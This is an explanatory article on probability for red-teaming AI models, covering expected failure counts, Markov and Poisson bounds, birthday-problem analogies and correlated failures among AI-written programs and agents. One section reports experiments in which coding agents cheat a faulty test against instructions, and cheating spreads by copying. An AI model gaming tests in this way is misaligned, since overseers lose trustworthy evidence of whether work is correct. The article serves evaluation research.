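# Expected Failure Counts and the Probability of Any Failure in Large Red-Teaming Sets

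## The expected number of failures and the chance of at least one

A red-teaming set is a collection of prompts or tasks meant to make an AI model fail, together with a rule for judging each output. A run is one output sampled from the model on one prompt and judged by that rule. The failure rate is the probability that a single run fails, averaged over a stated distribution of prompts. Evaluators mostly estimate this rate by sampling outputs, labeling every one and counting the failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that the work required grows in inverse proportion to the failure rate.

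MLCommons, a nonprofit that builds AI benchmarks, runs a large test of this kind. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe its official set of 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of twelve kinds of hazard. A panel of language models judges whether each response violates the rules, and the score is the percentage that do. To earn the top grade, "Excellent", a system must score 0.1% or less. A system with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% will still fail 12 times, on average, in the 12,000 runs.

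The 0.1% would reflect both the system and how it was tested. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, stresses that a harm rate depends on the model, the method of eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model (the attackers assumed in the test) and the sampling protocol. For example, changing the judge can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

### How often, and whether at all

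How often a model fails can be expressed as a rate or as an expected count, written λ, which is the average number of failures over imagined repetitions of the whole test. Whether the model fails at all is a matter of probability, the chance of one or more failures in the test. People can easily mistake the expected count for this probability, partly because the two can be very close when failures are rare.

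Whether the expected number of failures or the chance of at least one matters more depends on the harm. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks, the failure rates of seven leading models ran from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for GPT-5.4. All seven failed at least once, so only the rate distinguishes them. When a single instance of a harm would be a disaster, a developer cares much more about the difference between zero failures and one than between three and four.

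The answers can also lead to different conclusions about the same model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several models 313 harmful requests, without using tricks to get round the models' safety training. When they took one output per request, always choosing the most likely next piece of text, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they drew 10,000 random samples per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figure rose from 1.6% to 63.9%. Many of these requests had a low chance of producing a harmful answer in any one run, but produced at least one over thousands of runs.

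In the same paper, Angell and colleagues imagine a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. They treat the probability of at least one harmful output as approximately equal to the expected count, which is 1. But if the queries fail independently, the probability is only 0.632, and more than a third of days would pass with no harmful output.

### The expected count is a sum

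To derive the expected count, number the runs from 1 to n, and let I₁ be 1 if run 1 fails and 0 if it passes, with I₂, I₃ and so on for the other runs. Probabilists call these indicator variables. If run i fails with probability pᵢ, the average value of its indicator is

1 × pᵢ + 0 × (1 − pᵢ) = pᵢ

The number of failures, X, is just the sum of the indicators, and the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. So

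λ = E[X] = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ = n × (average failure probability)

The probability of failure need not be the same for every prompt. Suppose 11,880 of 12,000 prompts never make a model fail, and each of the other 120 makes it fail one time in ten. The expected number of failures is 12, the same as for a model that fails on every prompt one time in a thousand.

The runs don't have to be independent either. Devadas (2026), in *Useful Facts and Definitions*, a handout for a computer security course at MIT, notes that the rule for sums holds "whether or not the variables are independent". The proof in Cash (2021), in *Discrete Probability Theory*, shows why. An expectation is a weighted sum over all possible outcomes. In each outcome the total is the value of one variable plus the value of the other, so the weighted sum splits into two, and neither part depends on how the variables are related.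 The lecturer in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lec 23* (2010) illustrates this with two fair coins glued together so that they always match. They show either no heads or two, but the average is still one head, as it is for two loose coins.

The expected number of failures does not depend on whether queries are independent. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, calculates it by multiplying a measured failure rate by the expected number of queries. GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful outputs in about 1.26% of runs on 90 test prompts, so the expected number in 100,000 queries is 1,262. Broadwater says the formula assumes independent queries under fixed operating conditions. The fixed conditions matter because a rate measured in one setting may not hold in another. Independence would matter for the chance of at least one failure, or for how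 far a given day's total might stray from 1,262.

### Markov's inequality

An expected count does not determine the probability of any failure, but it does put a ceiling on it. Because X is a whole number that is never negative, the proof takes two lines:

λ = 1·P(X = 1) + 2·P(X = 2) + 3·P(X = 3) + …

≥ P(X = 1) + P(X = 2) + P(X = 3) + … = P(X ≥ 1)

Each term in the upper line is at least as large as the one below it, which is enough to prove the result. This is the simplest case of Markov's inequality. Applied to a red-teaming set, it gives the Markov bound: the probability of any failure is at most the expected number of failures.

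The general form covers any threshold t above zero:

P(X ≥ t) ≤ λ/t

We can prove it by dropping every term of the sum in which X is below t and replacing the multiplier in each remaining term with t. Cash explains the idea with exam marks. If no mark can be negative, at most half the class can score double the average or more, because a larger group would make the average higher than it is even if everyone else scored zero.

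The ceiling depends only on λ, so it too holds without independence. For a count of separate events, it is the same as the union bound: the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. The lecturer in MIT OpenCourseWare's recording applies it to a panel of experts who list 100 ways a nuclear plant could melt down, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of a meltdown from any of them is then at most 1 in 10,000. The experts do not have to work out whether an earthquake makes an operator's error more likely. That is much of the bound's appeal for language models too, because usually nobody knows how one failure affects the chance of another.

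However, the bound gives no information once λ reaches 1, because no probability can exceed 1. *How to upper-bound the probability of something bad*, by the computer scientist Aaronson, gives a ten-step plan. The first step is that 1 is always an upper bound, and the second is to try Markov's inequality and the union bound. When the expected count is 1 or more, the second step doesn't improve on the first. An example from the MIT lecture shows that the same expected count can then be compatible with very different probabilities. It has 1,000 possible causes of a meltdown, each with a probability of 1 in 100, so λ = 10. The chance of a meltdown is only 1 in 100 if the causes always strike together, but if they are independent, the chance of avoiding one is below 1 in 22,000.

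When the expected count is above 1, the general form still gives a useful bound if the threshold is higher than the expected count. Leighton and van Dijk (2010), in *Notes for Recitation 23*, consider 1,000 loans, each with a 5% chance of default. Here λ = 50, which is useless as a ceiling on the chance of any default, but the chance that all 1,000 default is at most 50/1,000, or 1 in 20. This bound can't be improved without knowing more about the loans, because the chance is exactly 1 in 20 if they either all default or all don't. Similarly, a system with an expected count of 12 on the AILuminate prompts has at most a 1 in 10 chance of failing 120 times or more.

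### Matching birthdays

A failure can span more than one run. Two answers that contradict each other form a failing pair, even if neither is wrong by itself, so an evaluator looking for contradictions has to count pairs. The standard example of counting pairs is the birthday problem, which asks how likely it is that at least two people in a group share a birthday. People usually simplify the problem by assuming that all 365 days are equally likely and that birthdays are independent.

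A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/365. With 23 people there are 253 pairs, so the expected number of matching pairs is

λ = 253/365 = 0.693

To get the probability of a match, start from the chance that everyone's birthday is different. The second person must avoid one day, the third must avoid two, and so on up to the twenty-third, who must avoid 22:

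364/365 × 363/365 × … × 343/365 = 0.493

The probability of at least one match is therefore 0.507, well below the Markov bound of 0.693. With 10 people there are 45 pairs, and the expected count of 0.123 is close enough to the probability of 0.117 for most purposes.

The pairs are not mutually independent. If Ann shares a birthday with Bob, and Bob with Carol, then Ann and Carol must share one too, which makes three matching pairs. Adding up 253 probabilities of 1/365 still gives the expected number of matching pairs, for the same reason as with the glued coins.

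The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of people. Going from 10 people to 23 multiplies the group size by 2.3 and the expected count of matches by 5.6. Cash finds that the expected count passes 1 at 28 people, where the Markov bound is no longer useful, yet about a third of groups of that size still have no match. Similarly, if an evaluator checks every pair of answers for contradictions, doubling the number of answers roughly quadruples the expected number of contradictions, provided the chance of a contradiction per pair stays the same.

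### Clump size

The gap between 0.693 and 0.507 has an exact explanation. By the total expectation theorem, which Devadas and Lehman (2005), in *Expected Value II*, state and prove, one can split an average into cases, take the average within each case, and weight it by the probability of the case. Split the imagined repetitions of a test into those with no failures and those with at least one:

λ = P(X = 0) × 0 + P(X ≥ 1) × E[X | X ≥ 1]

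The first term vanishes, which leaves

λ = P(X ≥ 1) × E[X | X ≥ 1]

The last factor, the clump size, is the average number of failures given that there is at least one. It equals the expected count divided by the probability of any failure, whatever the dependence between runs, as long as failure is possible. For 23 people it is 0.693/0.507, or about 1.37, so groups with at least one matching pair have about 1.37 matching pairs on average. For 10 people it is 1.05. The Markov bound also follows from the identity, because the clump size is at least one. The bound is exact only if two failures never occur in the same test.

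Take a red-teaming set of 1,000 runs in which each run has a 1 in 2,000 chance of failing. The expected count is 0.5 however the failures fall, but the probability of any failure depends heavily on it:

| How the failures fall | Expected count | Probability of any failure | Clump size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never more than one per test | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Independently of one another | 0.5 | 0.394 | 1.27 |
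| All 1,000 runs fail together or none does | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 1,000 |

An evaluator who knows only that λ = 0.5 can conclude that the probability of any failure is at most one half, but can't rule out any row of the table. The bottom row is an extreme case, but real failures do clump. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that when problems were built by filling templates with different values, a small subset of the values accounted for a large share of the models' errors, and that this pattern persisted when a model was given the same problem repeatedly. A test that draws one of those problems and runs it many times will tend to produce several failures together. The expected count then overstates the chance of any failure by a factor equal to the clump size.

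## Define what counts as a failure and compute the expected number

An evaluator must decide what counts as one failure before computing how many to expect. The simplest unit is a failing run. Someone who runs each prompt several times may prefer to count the prompts that fail at least once. An evaluator who wants to count contradictions, or mistakes that several agents make together, needs to count failing tuples (groups of runs, prompts or agents judged together).

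The choice can change the total enormously. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI coding agents write 48 working programs from one specification, a missile-launch decision rule that Knight and Leveson had given to 27 human programmers in a 1986 experiment. They ran every program on the same million random inputs and marked it wrong if any of its 241 output bits differed from a reference program's. They also worked out how every possible team of three programs would do by majority vote, treating a team as wrong whenever at least two of its members were. One could count the failures in at least five ways:

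| What counts as one failure | Chances to fail | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| A program is wrong on one input | 48 million | about 18,600 |
| A program is wrong on at least one input | 48 | 21 |
| Two or more programs are wrong on the same input | 1 million | 429 |
| A team of three is wrong on one input | 17.3 billion | about 2.27 million |
| A team of three is wrong on at least one input | 17,296 | 5,452 |

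The two approximate totals are the averages that Ron and colleagues give, 387.44 failures per program and 130.99 per team, multiplied by the number of programs or teams. A team can fail only on an input where at least two programs fail, so all 2.27 million team failures come from the same 429 inputs. On average, more than 5,000 teams fail on each of those inputs.

The probability of any failure is the same whether one counts failing runs or failing prompts, because some run fails exactly when some prompt fails at least once. Counting prompts gives a Markov bound that is at least as low, since there can't be more failing prompts than failing runs. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 makes a model fail every time and the others never do. If a test draws 1,000 prompts at random and runs each ten times, the expected number of failing runs is 1, which gives no useful upper bound on the probability of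 any failure. The expected number of failing prompts is 0.1, so that probability is at most 10%. An evaluator who wants to know how much harmful output the model produces would still need to count runs.

A stricter definition counts a prompt as a failure only if it fails on every one of k runs, which suits an evaluator looking for prompts that break a model reliably. In the earlier set of 12,000 prompts, 120 make the model fail one time in ten and the rest never do. If each prompt gets three independent runs, the expected counts are 36 failing runs, 32.5 prompts that fail at least once and 0.12 prompts that fail all three times.

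### Counting tuples

If any k of n items can form a tuple, the expected number of failing tuples is

λ = C(n,k) × q

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and q is the probability that a tuple fails, averaged over all tuples. For pairs, C(n,2) = n(n − 1)/2, as in the birthday problem. The formula is the same sum of indicators as before, with one indicator per tuple instead of one per run.

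Suppose an evaluator asks a model 2,000 questions and looks for answers that contradict each other. There are 2,000 × 1,999/2 = 1,999,000 pairs of answers. If one pair in a million contains a contradiction, the expected number of contradictory pairs is λ ≈ 2. With 4,000 questions, λ roughly quadruples to 8. The number of larger tuples grows even faster. For example, 2,000 answers form about 1.33 billion triples, and 4,000 answers form about eight times as many. Even a tiny failure rate per tuple can therefore produce an expected count too high for the Markov bound to be useful.

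The rate has to be an average over the same tuples that the evaluator counts. Suppose the 2,000 questions cover 200 topics, with ten questions each, and only answers on the same topic can contradict each other. Each topic has 45 pairs, for 9,000 in all. If one in 4,500 of those pairs is contradictory, the expected count is again 2. But multiplying that same-topic rate by all 1,999,000 pairs would give 444.

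The quadrupling also depends on whether the new prompts add topics or extend existing ones. Adding 200 new topics of ten questions each only doubles the number of same-topic pairs, to 18,000. Adding ten questions to each existing topic raises it to 38,000, a little over four times as many.

Each of the 2,000 answers belongs to 1,999 pairs, so one bad answer can produce many contradictions. This affects how close the expected number of contradictions is to the probability of at least one.

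### Finding the chance that one tuple fails

Adding up the tuples does not require independence, but it is easy to assume independence by accident when calculating q. If each member of a tuple fails with probability p, the chance that all k fail is pᵏ when the members fail independently, but not in general.

Imagine three agents that each fail on 1% of tasks. Under independence, all three fail on the same task with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. Now suppose a tenth of each agent's failures come from a cause that all three share, such as a misleading sentence in their common instructions. The cause strikes one task in a thousand, and whenever it does, all three fail. Their other failures coincide only by chance, so

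q ≈ 0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001

This is a thousand times the figure from multiplication. Over 1,000 tasks, an evaluator who multiplied would calculate λ = 0.001 and report that the chance of a joint failure is at most 0.1%. The true expected count is about 1, and if the tasks are independent of one another, the chance of at least one joint failure is about 63%. Markov's inequality still holds, but the evaluator applied it to the wrong expected count.

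The members of a tuple can't all fail together more often than the most reliable member fails, however their failures are related. For the three agents, q is therefore at most 1%, and the expected count over 1,000 tasks is at most 10. This bound is safe, but it is too loose to limit the chance of at least one joint failure across the set. For a better estimate, the evaluator needs evidence about how the agents fail together, ideally from running them on the same tasks and counting the joint failures.

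Differences between prompts can have the same effect as a shared cause. In the set of 12,000 prompts, the average failure rate is 0.1%. Cubing that average and multiplying by 12,000 gives an expected 0.000012 prompts that fail all three times. The correct number is 0.12, which is 10,000 times larger, because the failures all come from the same 120 prompts, each of which fails 10% of the time. The error occurs even though the runs on each prompt are independent. The evaluator has to cube each prompt's own failure rate first and then add the results.

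For pairs, a correlation is enough to correct the calculation. If both members fail with probability p and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, then

q = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 1% and ρ = 0.1, the probability q of a joint failure is 0.00109, about eleven times the 0.0001 expected under independence. When failures are rare, even a weak correlation can account for most of the joint failures.

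With three or more members, the correlations between pairs no longer determine q. Suppose three agents each fail half the time, and every pair has a correlation of zero. If they are fully independent, all three fail together one time in eight. But suppose that on each task either no agent fails or exactly two do, with the four possible patterns equally likely. Each agent still fails half the time and each pair is still uncorrelated, but all three never fail together. The failure rates and correlations are also the same if either exactly one agent fails or all three do, again with four equally likely patterns, but then all three fail together one time in four.

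Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this limitation in general and measures how much it matters for real models. On 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), all 67 models tested failed. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.1%, and a version that used a separate correlation for every pair predicted 2.3%. Because only 17 problems are involved, Chen gives a wide range, 1.7 to 3.4, for the ratio of the observed rate to the 2.1% prediction. Even at the low end, someone who had measured every pairwise correlation would have set q too low. An error in the answer key could also make every model appear to fail, so an evaluator should check such problems by hand.

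### Programs that share mistakes

Engineers have long hoped to get reliable software by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the programs' outputs. This works best if the programs fail independently, and researchers have tested whether AI-written programs do.

The 48 programs in the experiment by Ron and colleagues did not fail independently. If they had, given how often each program was wrong, two or more would have been wrong on about 115 of the million inputs. The actual number was 429, or 3.7 times as many. Among programs in the same language, the ratio was far larger, from about 17 for Python to 155 for Pascal. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains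 them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents. Voting still cut the average number of failures by about two-thirds.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, give a simple check for a pair of programs. If one fails F₁ of T tests and the other fails F₂, chance alone would give an average of

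F₁ × F₂/T

shared failures. Two programs that each fail 10 of 100 tests should therefore share one failure on average. An evaluator who finds that they share eight has good evidence of dependence, and should estimate q as 8/100, not 1/100.

The check assumes that every test is equally likely to cause a failure. Because some tests are harder than others, Nogueira and colleagues analyzed ordinary tests and edge cases separately. This helps distinguish shared reasoning errors from failures due to difficulty alone, but an evaluator who only wants q doesn't need the distinction, because a test that both programs fail is a joint failure whatever the cause.

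In a study of twelve models and 224 programming problems, programs failed on the same tests far more often than expected by chance. Taking a majority vote among three programs improved reliability only 43% as much as it would have if failures were independent. When all the programs came from the same model, the figure fell below 30%.

Using different models therefore helps, but it doesn't make failures independent, and using better models may not either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

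### Agents that copy each other

The programs in these experiments had no contact with one another, but agents that work in teams can see each other's output, so one failure can cause another.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An agent counted as cheating if it broke the rules to pass the faulty test. It could stay honest by reporting the test or submitting correct code that failed it. Software flagged suspicious submissions, which language models then checked without being told the agent's experimental condition.

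Among agents using gpt-5.6-luna, 7% cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The team instructions account for some of the cheating, because they included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to single agents with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated.

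Another experiment isolates the effect of the cheat by changing only how many accepted cheats the record contained. For gpt-4.1, the cheating rate rose from 9% with none to 86% with one. Suppose three such agents work in turn, each seeing what the earlier ones submitted. Cubing 9% gives a chance of 0.07% that all three cheat. If the first cheats with probability 9%, and the second and third each follow with probability 86%, the chance is

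0.09 × 0.86 × 0.86 = 6.7%

or about 90 times higher. This is only a rough illustration, since it applies the rate for one visible cheat to the third agent, which would see two.

Copying also changes the failure rates of individual agents. In the earlier example with a shared cause, each agent still failed on 1% of tasks. Here the second agent cheats 86% of the time if the first one did and 9% of the time if it didn't, or about 16% overall. The expected number of cheats among the first two agents is therefore 0.25, not the 0.18 an evaluator would get by doubling 9%. Expectations still add, but evaluators have to measure each agent's rate under the conditions it will face in the team.

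Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see six neighbors' previous code. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Averaging the two problems would hide how strongly the failures depend on the task.

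Even after an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them copied them. But Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

These results are strong evidence that one agent's failure can cause another's, because Vaid controlled what the agents saw. They are weaker evidence about how often joint failures happen in ordinary use, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. An evaluator could use the same method, planting a failure and measuring how often other agents repeat it, but would need new numbers for a different system.

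### How fault trees treat common causes

Engineers who assess nuclear plants face a similar calculation. They draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the component failures that could cause it. From the tree they find the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures sufficient to make the system fail. In the terms used here, each cut set is a tuple that fails when all its components fail.

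Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in *Fault Tree Handbook*, estimate the chance of system failure by adding the probabilities of the cut sets. They call this the rare event approximation. It errs on the high side, and they say it is generally within 10% of the true value when the result is below 0.1. They add the probabilities one by one instead of multiplying a single q by C(n,k) because cut sets can differ in size and probability.

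The handbook calculates the probability of each cut set by multiplying the probabilities of its components. Vesely and colleagues warn that this assumes independence, and that the true values for sets of two or more components may be "quite higher". For a system that no single component can bring down, they consider the results useful for comparing designs, but not as absolute probabilities when the dependence is substantial.

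Their pressure tank example shows how much this can matter. Its fault tree has five cut sets with one component and 24 with two. Suppose every component fails with probability 1 in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the single components contribute 0.005 to the total and the pairs only 0.000024, which is small enough to ignore. If a tenth of each component's failures also disable the other component in its pair, the pairs contribute about 0.0024, roughly a third of the total.

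The handbook deals with common causes in a separate step. An operator might miscalibrate every sensor, or a burst steam pipe might disable all the instruments in a panel. To find such weak points, engineers list what components might have in common, such as manufacturer, location, maintenance or exposure to heat. They label each component with these traits and pick out the cut sets whose components all share a label. They then decide which of those sets need action, using past failures, further calculation or engineering judgment. Vesely and colleagues call this last step the most difficult and time-consuming.

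An evaluator of AI agents could do the same with the underlying model, the instructions, the tools, any shared record of work and the task specification. The specification is included because the programs that confused the two circles were written in different languages by different companies' agents, but all the agents worked from the same specification. Once the evaluator finds a plausible shared cause, they add its probability to the sum as a separate term, like the 0.001 for the three agents.

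Analysts can also overcorrect. In later guidance, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes choosing which components to group together as a key step in modeling common causes, and warns that uncertainties can lead analysts to overestimate the potential for common-cause failure. The same could happen with agents. In Vaid's experiments, gpt-4.1 usually copied an accepted cheat and Claude Opus 5.5 never did, so an evaluator who applied gpt-4.1's copying rate to a team of both models would overstate the chance that all its members cheat.

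## Check whether the expected number is close to the probability

The Markov bound guarantees that the probability of any failure is at most λ. To work out how much lower it is, an evaluator has to know or assume something about how the failures are related. The simplest assumption is independence, which gives an exact answer.

### Independent failures

If run i fails with probability pᵢ, it passes with probability 1 − pᵢ. When the runs are independent, the chance that they all pass is the product of these numbers, so

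P(X ≥ 1) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

When p is small, 1 − p is very close to e^(−p), where e is about 2.718. Making that replacement in every factor turns the product into e^(−λ), which leaves

P(X ≥ 1) ≈ 1 − e^(−λ)

Probabilists call this a Poisson approximation. The Poisson distribution is the standard model for counts of rare events, and e^(−λ) is the chance that a Poisson count with average λ is zero.

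| Expected count (λ) | Probability of any failure, 1 − e^(−λ) | How far λ overstates it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00995 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.393 | 27% |
| 1 | 0.632 | 58% |
| 3 | 0.950 | 216% |

For small λ, the last column is about λ/2. To see why, write the probability as a series:

1 − e^(−λ) = λ − λ²/2 + λ³/6 − …

The expected count λ is only the first term of the series for the probability, so it overstates the probability by about λ²/2, a relative error of about λ/2. This estimate of the relative error is accurate at λ = 0.1, where it gives 5%, but too low at λ = 1, where it gives 50% and the true figure is 58%. An evaluator who can tolerate a 10% overstatement can report λ as the probability when λ is at most about 0.19.

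The approximation 1 − e^(−λ) has an error of its own, which depends on the individual probabilities. In lecture notes for a computer science course, Tassarotti (2019), in *CSCI 2244*, gives a limit for independent failures: the error is at most

(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²) × (1 − e^(−λ))/λ

If every run has the same failure rate p, the Poisson approximation, 1 − e^(−λ), differs from the exact probability of any failure by less than p, however many runs there are. The approximation is worse when a few prompts account for most of the risk. For example, when the expected number of failures, λ, is 0.5, the approximation gives 0.393. The exact probability is 0.394 if 500 runs each fail one time in 1,000, 0.410 if five runs each fail one time in ten and the rest never fail, and 0.5 if one run fails half the time and the rest never fail. An evaluator who knows that a few prompts are much riskier than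 the rest should calculate the exact probability by multiplying together each run's probability of not failing and subtracting the result from 1, which can be done in one spreadsheet column.

The Poisson figure is slightly too low in all three tests. It is always too low for independent runs, because 1 − p is never greater than e^(−p).

### A million queries a day

The footnote in which Angell and colleagues imagine a million daily queries shows what can go wrong when λ is not small. With n for the number of queries and ε for the failure rate, it contains the line

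1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ≈ nε = 1

The probability of any failure is 0.632, and the expected count, λ, is 1. The two would be close if λ²/2 were negligible, but here it is 0.5.

The sentence accompanying the formula is still correct, because such a model would produce at least one harmful output a day "on average". The 365 harmful outputs expected in a year would fall on about 231 days, with an average of 1.58 on each.

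The same line would have been fine for a smaller deployment. With 10,000 queries a day, λ is 0.01 and the expected count is within half a percent of the probability. Over a week at a million queries a day, λ is 7 and the probability is 0.999, so the two are hard to confuse. They are easiest to confuse near λ = 1, where the expected count still looks like a probability.

It doesn't affect the footnote's point that rare failures will happen at scale. Diaconis and Mosteller (1989), in *Methods for studying coincidences*, make the same point about coincidences and call it the law of truly large numbers. *Coincidences* (Singal, 2004) quotes their observation that one-in-a-million events must be plentiful in a population of 250 million. If each person has a one-in-a-million chance of such an event every day, λ is 250 a day, and if those chances are independent, the chance of a day without any is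 negligible.

The figure of 0.632 also assumes that failures are independent, but real users often send similar queries. The Poisson approximation still holds under some kinds of dependence but not others.

### When the approximation survives dependence

In 1975 Louis Chen adapted a method Charles Stein had devised for the normal distribution to bound the error of the Poisson approximation for dependent events. *Two Moments Suffice for Poisson Approximations* (Arratia, Goldstein and Gordon, 1989) gives the result in a form that is easy to use.

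Start by listing everything that could count as a failure, such as every run or every pair of answers. Give each possible failure i a neighborhood, which contains i itself and all the others whose outcomes are related to it. Then calculate three quantities:

- b₁ adds up pᵢ × pⱼ over every i and every j in its neighborhood, including i itself. It is large when neighborhoods are large.
- b₂ adds up the probability that i and j both happen, over every i and every other j in its neighborhood. It is large when one failure tends to bring others with it.
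- b₃ measures how much each failure still depends on what happens outside its neighborhood. It is zero if the neighborhoods capture all the dependence.

The Chen–Stein bound is then

|P(X = 0) − e^(−λ)| ≤ (b₁ + b₂ + b₃) × (1 − e^(−λ))/λ

The probability of any failure is 1 − P(X = 0), so its error is the same size as the error in P(X = 0). When runs are independent, each neighborhood contains only the run itself, so b₂ and b₃ are zero and the formula reduces to the limit in the lecture notes.

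Birthdays give a case where everything can be calculated. Among 23 people there are 253 pairs. A pair such as Ann and Bob is related to the pairs that include Ann or Bob, of which there are 42 besides itself, so each neighborhood has 43 members. Pairs with nobody in common are independent, which makes b₃ zero. The other two terms are

b₁ = 253 × 43/365² = 0.082

b₂ = 253 × 42/365² = 0.080

The probability in b₂ is 1/365² because Bob is equally likely to match Carol whether or not he matches Ann. The dependence appears only when one considers three pairs together. With λ = 0.693, the factor (1 − e^(−λ))/λ is 0.721, so the error is at most 0.116.

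The actual error is far smaller. The Poisson estimate is 0.500 and the true probability is 0.507. The estimate is almost exactly one half because 253/365 agrees with the natural logarithm of 2 to four digits, a coincidence that Arratia, Goldstein and Gordon (1990) note in *Poisson Approximation and the Chen-Stein Method*. The approximation also works for looser definitions of a match. If birthdays one day apart also count, the expected number of matching pairs among 23 people is 2.08 and the Poisson estimate is 0.875. The true probability is 0.888, according to DasGupta (2005) in *The matching, birthday and the strong birthday problem*.

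The Poisson approximation can be accurate even when every event depends on the others. When ten numbered cards are shuffled, whether one card lands in the position matching its number depends on where the others land. Yet DasGupta shows that the probability of no match agrees with the Poisson figure, 0.36788, to five decimal places. The expected number of matches is 1 for a pack of any size, so with ten cards the probability of at least one match is again 0.632. With only two cards, either both match or neither does, so the probability is 0.5. The approximation needs many possible failures, each of them unlikely.

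Tassarotti gives an example of how the Poisson approximation fails when the events being counted are likely. A collector opens 294 cereal boxes, each containing one of 50 equally common toys, and wants to know the chance of having the full set. Applying the approximation to the number of missing toys gives 0.877, close to the 0.874 from a simulation. Applying it to the number of different toys collected gives a 0.056 chance of having exactly 50. The second estimate is far off because each toy is almost certain to be in the collection, so the count does not follow a Poisson distribution even roughly. For the same reason, an evaluator should apply the approximation to failures, not passes.

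### Estimates that are too low

The Poisson estimate of the chance of at least one match is always too low when all birthdays are equally likely, but it can be too high when they are not. Arratia and colleagues give an example with five people and a seven-day week in which two-thirds of births fall on one day. The expected number of matching pairs is 4.63. The Poisson estimate of the chance of no match is 0.0098, but the true chance is 0.0118, so the estimate slightly overstates the chance of a match.

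The Poisson estimate has a larger error when failures exclude one another. Suppose an agent works through a task of 1,000 steps, the test stops at the first failure, and half of all tests end in a failure. No test has more than one failure, so the expected count, λ, and the probability of any failure are both 0.5. The Poisson estimate, 1 − e^(−λ), is 0.393, which understates the risk by about a fifth. λ is always an upper bound on the probability, but the Poisson estimate isn't, so an evaluator who needs a guaranteed upper bound should report λ.

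An error in λ can also matter more than the error from the approximation. The calculation for 23 people assumes that birthdays are equally likely to fall on any day. DasGupta describes a version in which every possible distribution of births over the year is equally plausible. The expected number of matching pairs then roughly doubles, and 17 people are enough for an even chance of a match. Similarly, an evaluator who assumes that prompts are spread evenly over topics will expect too few same-topic pairs if some topics are much more common than others.

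### Why triples are harder

Matching triples put the approximation under more strain. Among 88 people there are 109,736 groups of three, and each group shares a birthday with probability 1/365², so

λ = 109,736/365² = 0.824

The Poisson estimate is 0.561, but DasGupta calculates the exact probability as 0.511. The estimate is now too high, and the error is about seven times what it was for pairs.

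The problem comes from days that four people share, because four people form four different triples and one such day adds four to the count. The expected number of groups of four with the same birthday is only 0.048, but those groups contribute disproportionately to λ. They also account for most of the Chen–Stein bound. Two triples with two people in common both match if all four people share a birthday, and these overlaps contribute 0.575 to b₁ + b₂, which totals 0.709. The resulting bound on the error is 0.48, which is nearly useless. For 50 people, Arratia and colleagues obtain a Poisson estimate of 0.137, with an error bound of 0.060 and an actual error of 0.010.

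Tassarotti avoids most of the error by counting the days on which at least three people were born, so that a day counts once whether three or four people share it. For 88 people, the expected number of such days is 0.692, which gives a Poisson estimate of 0.500, within about 0.01 of the true probability. The Markov bound also improves, from 0.824 to 0.692.

What makes this work is that days compete for people. If many people were born on one day, fewer are left for the others, so the days are, if anything, slightly less likely to have triples together than they would be if they were independent. Probabilists call such events negatively related, and Tassarotti gives a limit on the error for them that needs only the mean and variance:

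(1 − e^(−λ)) × (1 − Var(X)/λ)

A formula from Diaconis and Mosteller avoids the repeated counting in much the same way. SAS's *The generalized birthday problem* (2023) gives it as computer code. With μ for the average number of people per day, here 88/365, the version for triples replaces λ with

365 × e^(−μ) × (μ³/6)/(1 − μ/4)

This is roughly the expected number of days with three or more people. It comes to 0.713, which gives a probability of 0.510. The statistical program R uses the same formula, and its manual page, R Documentation's *birthday {stats}*, warns that the formula is less accurate when the probability is very small.

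### One odd answer

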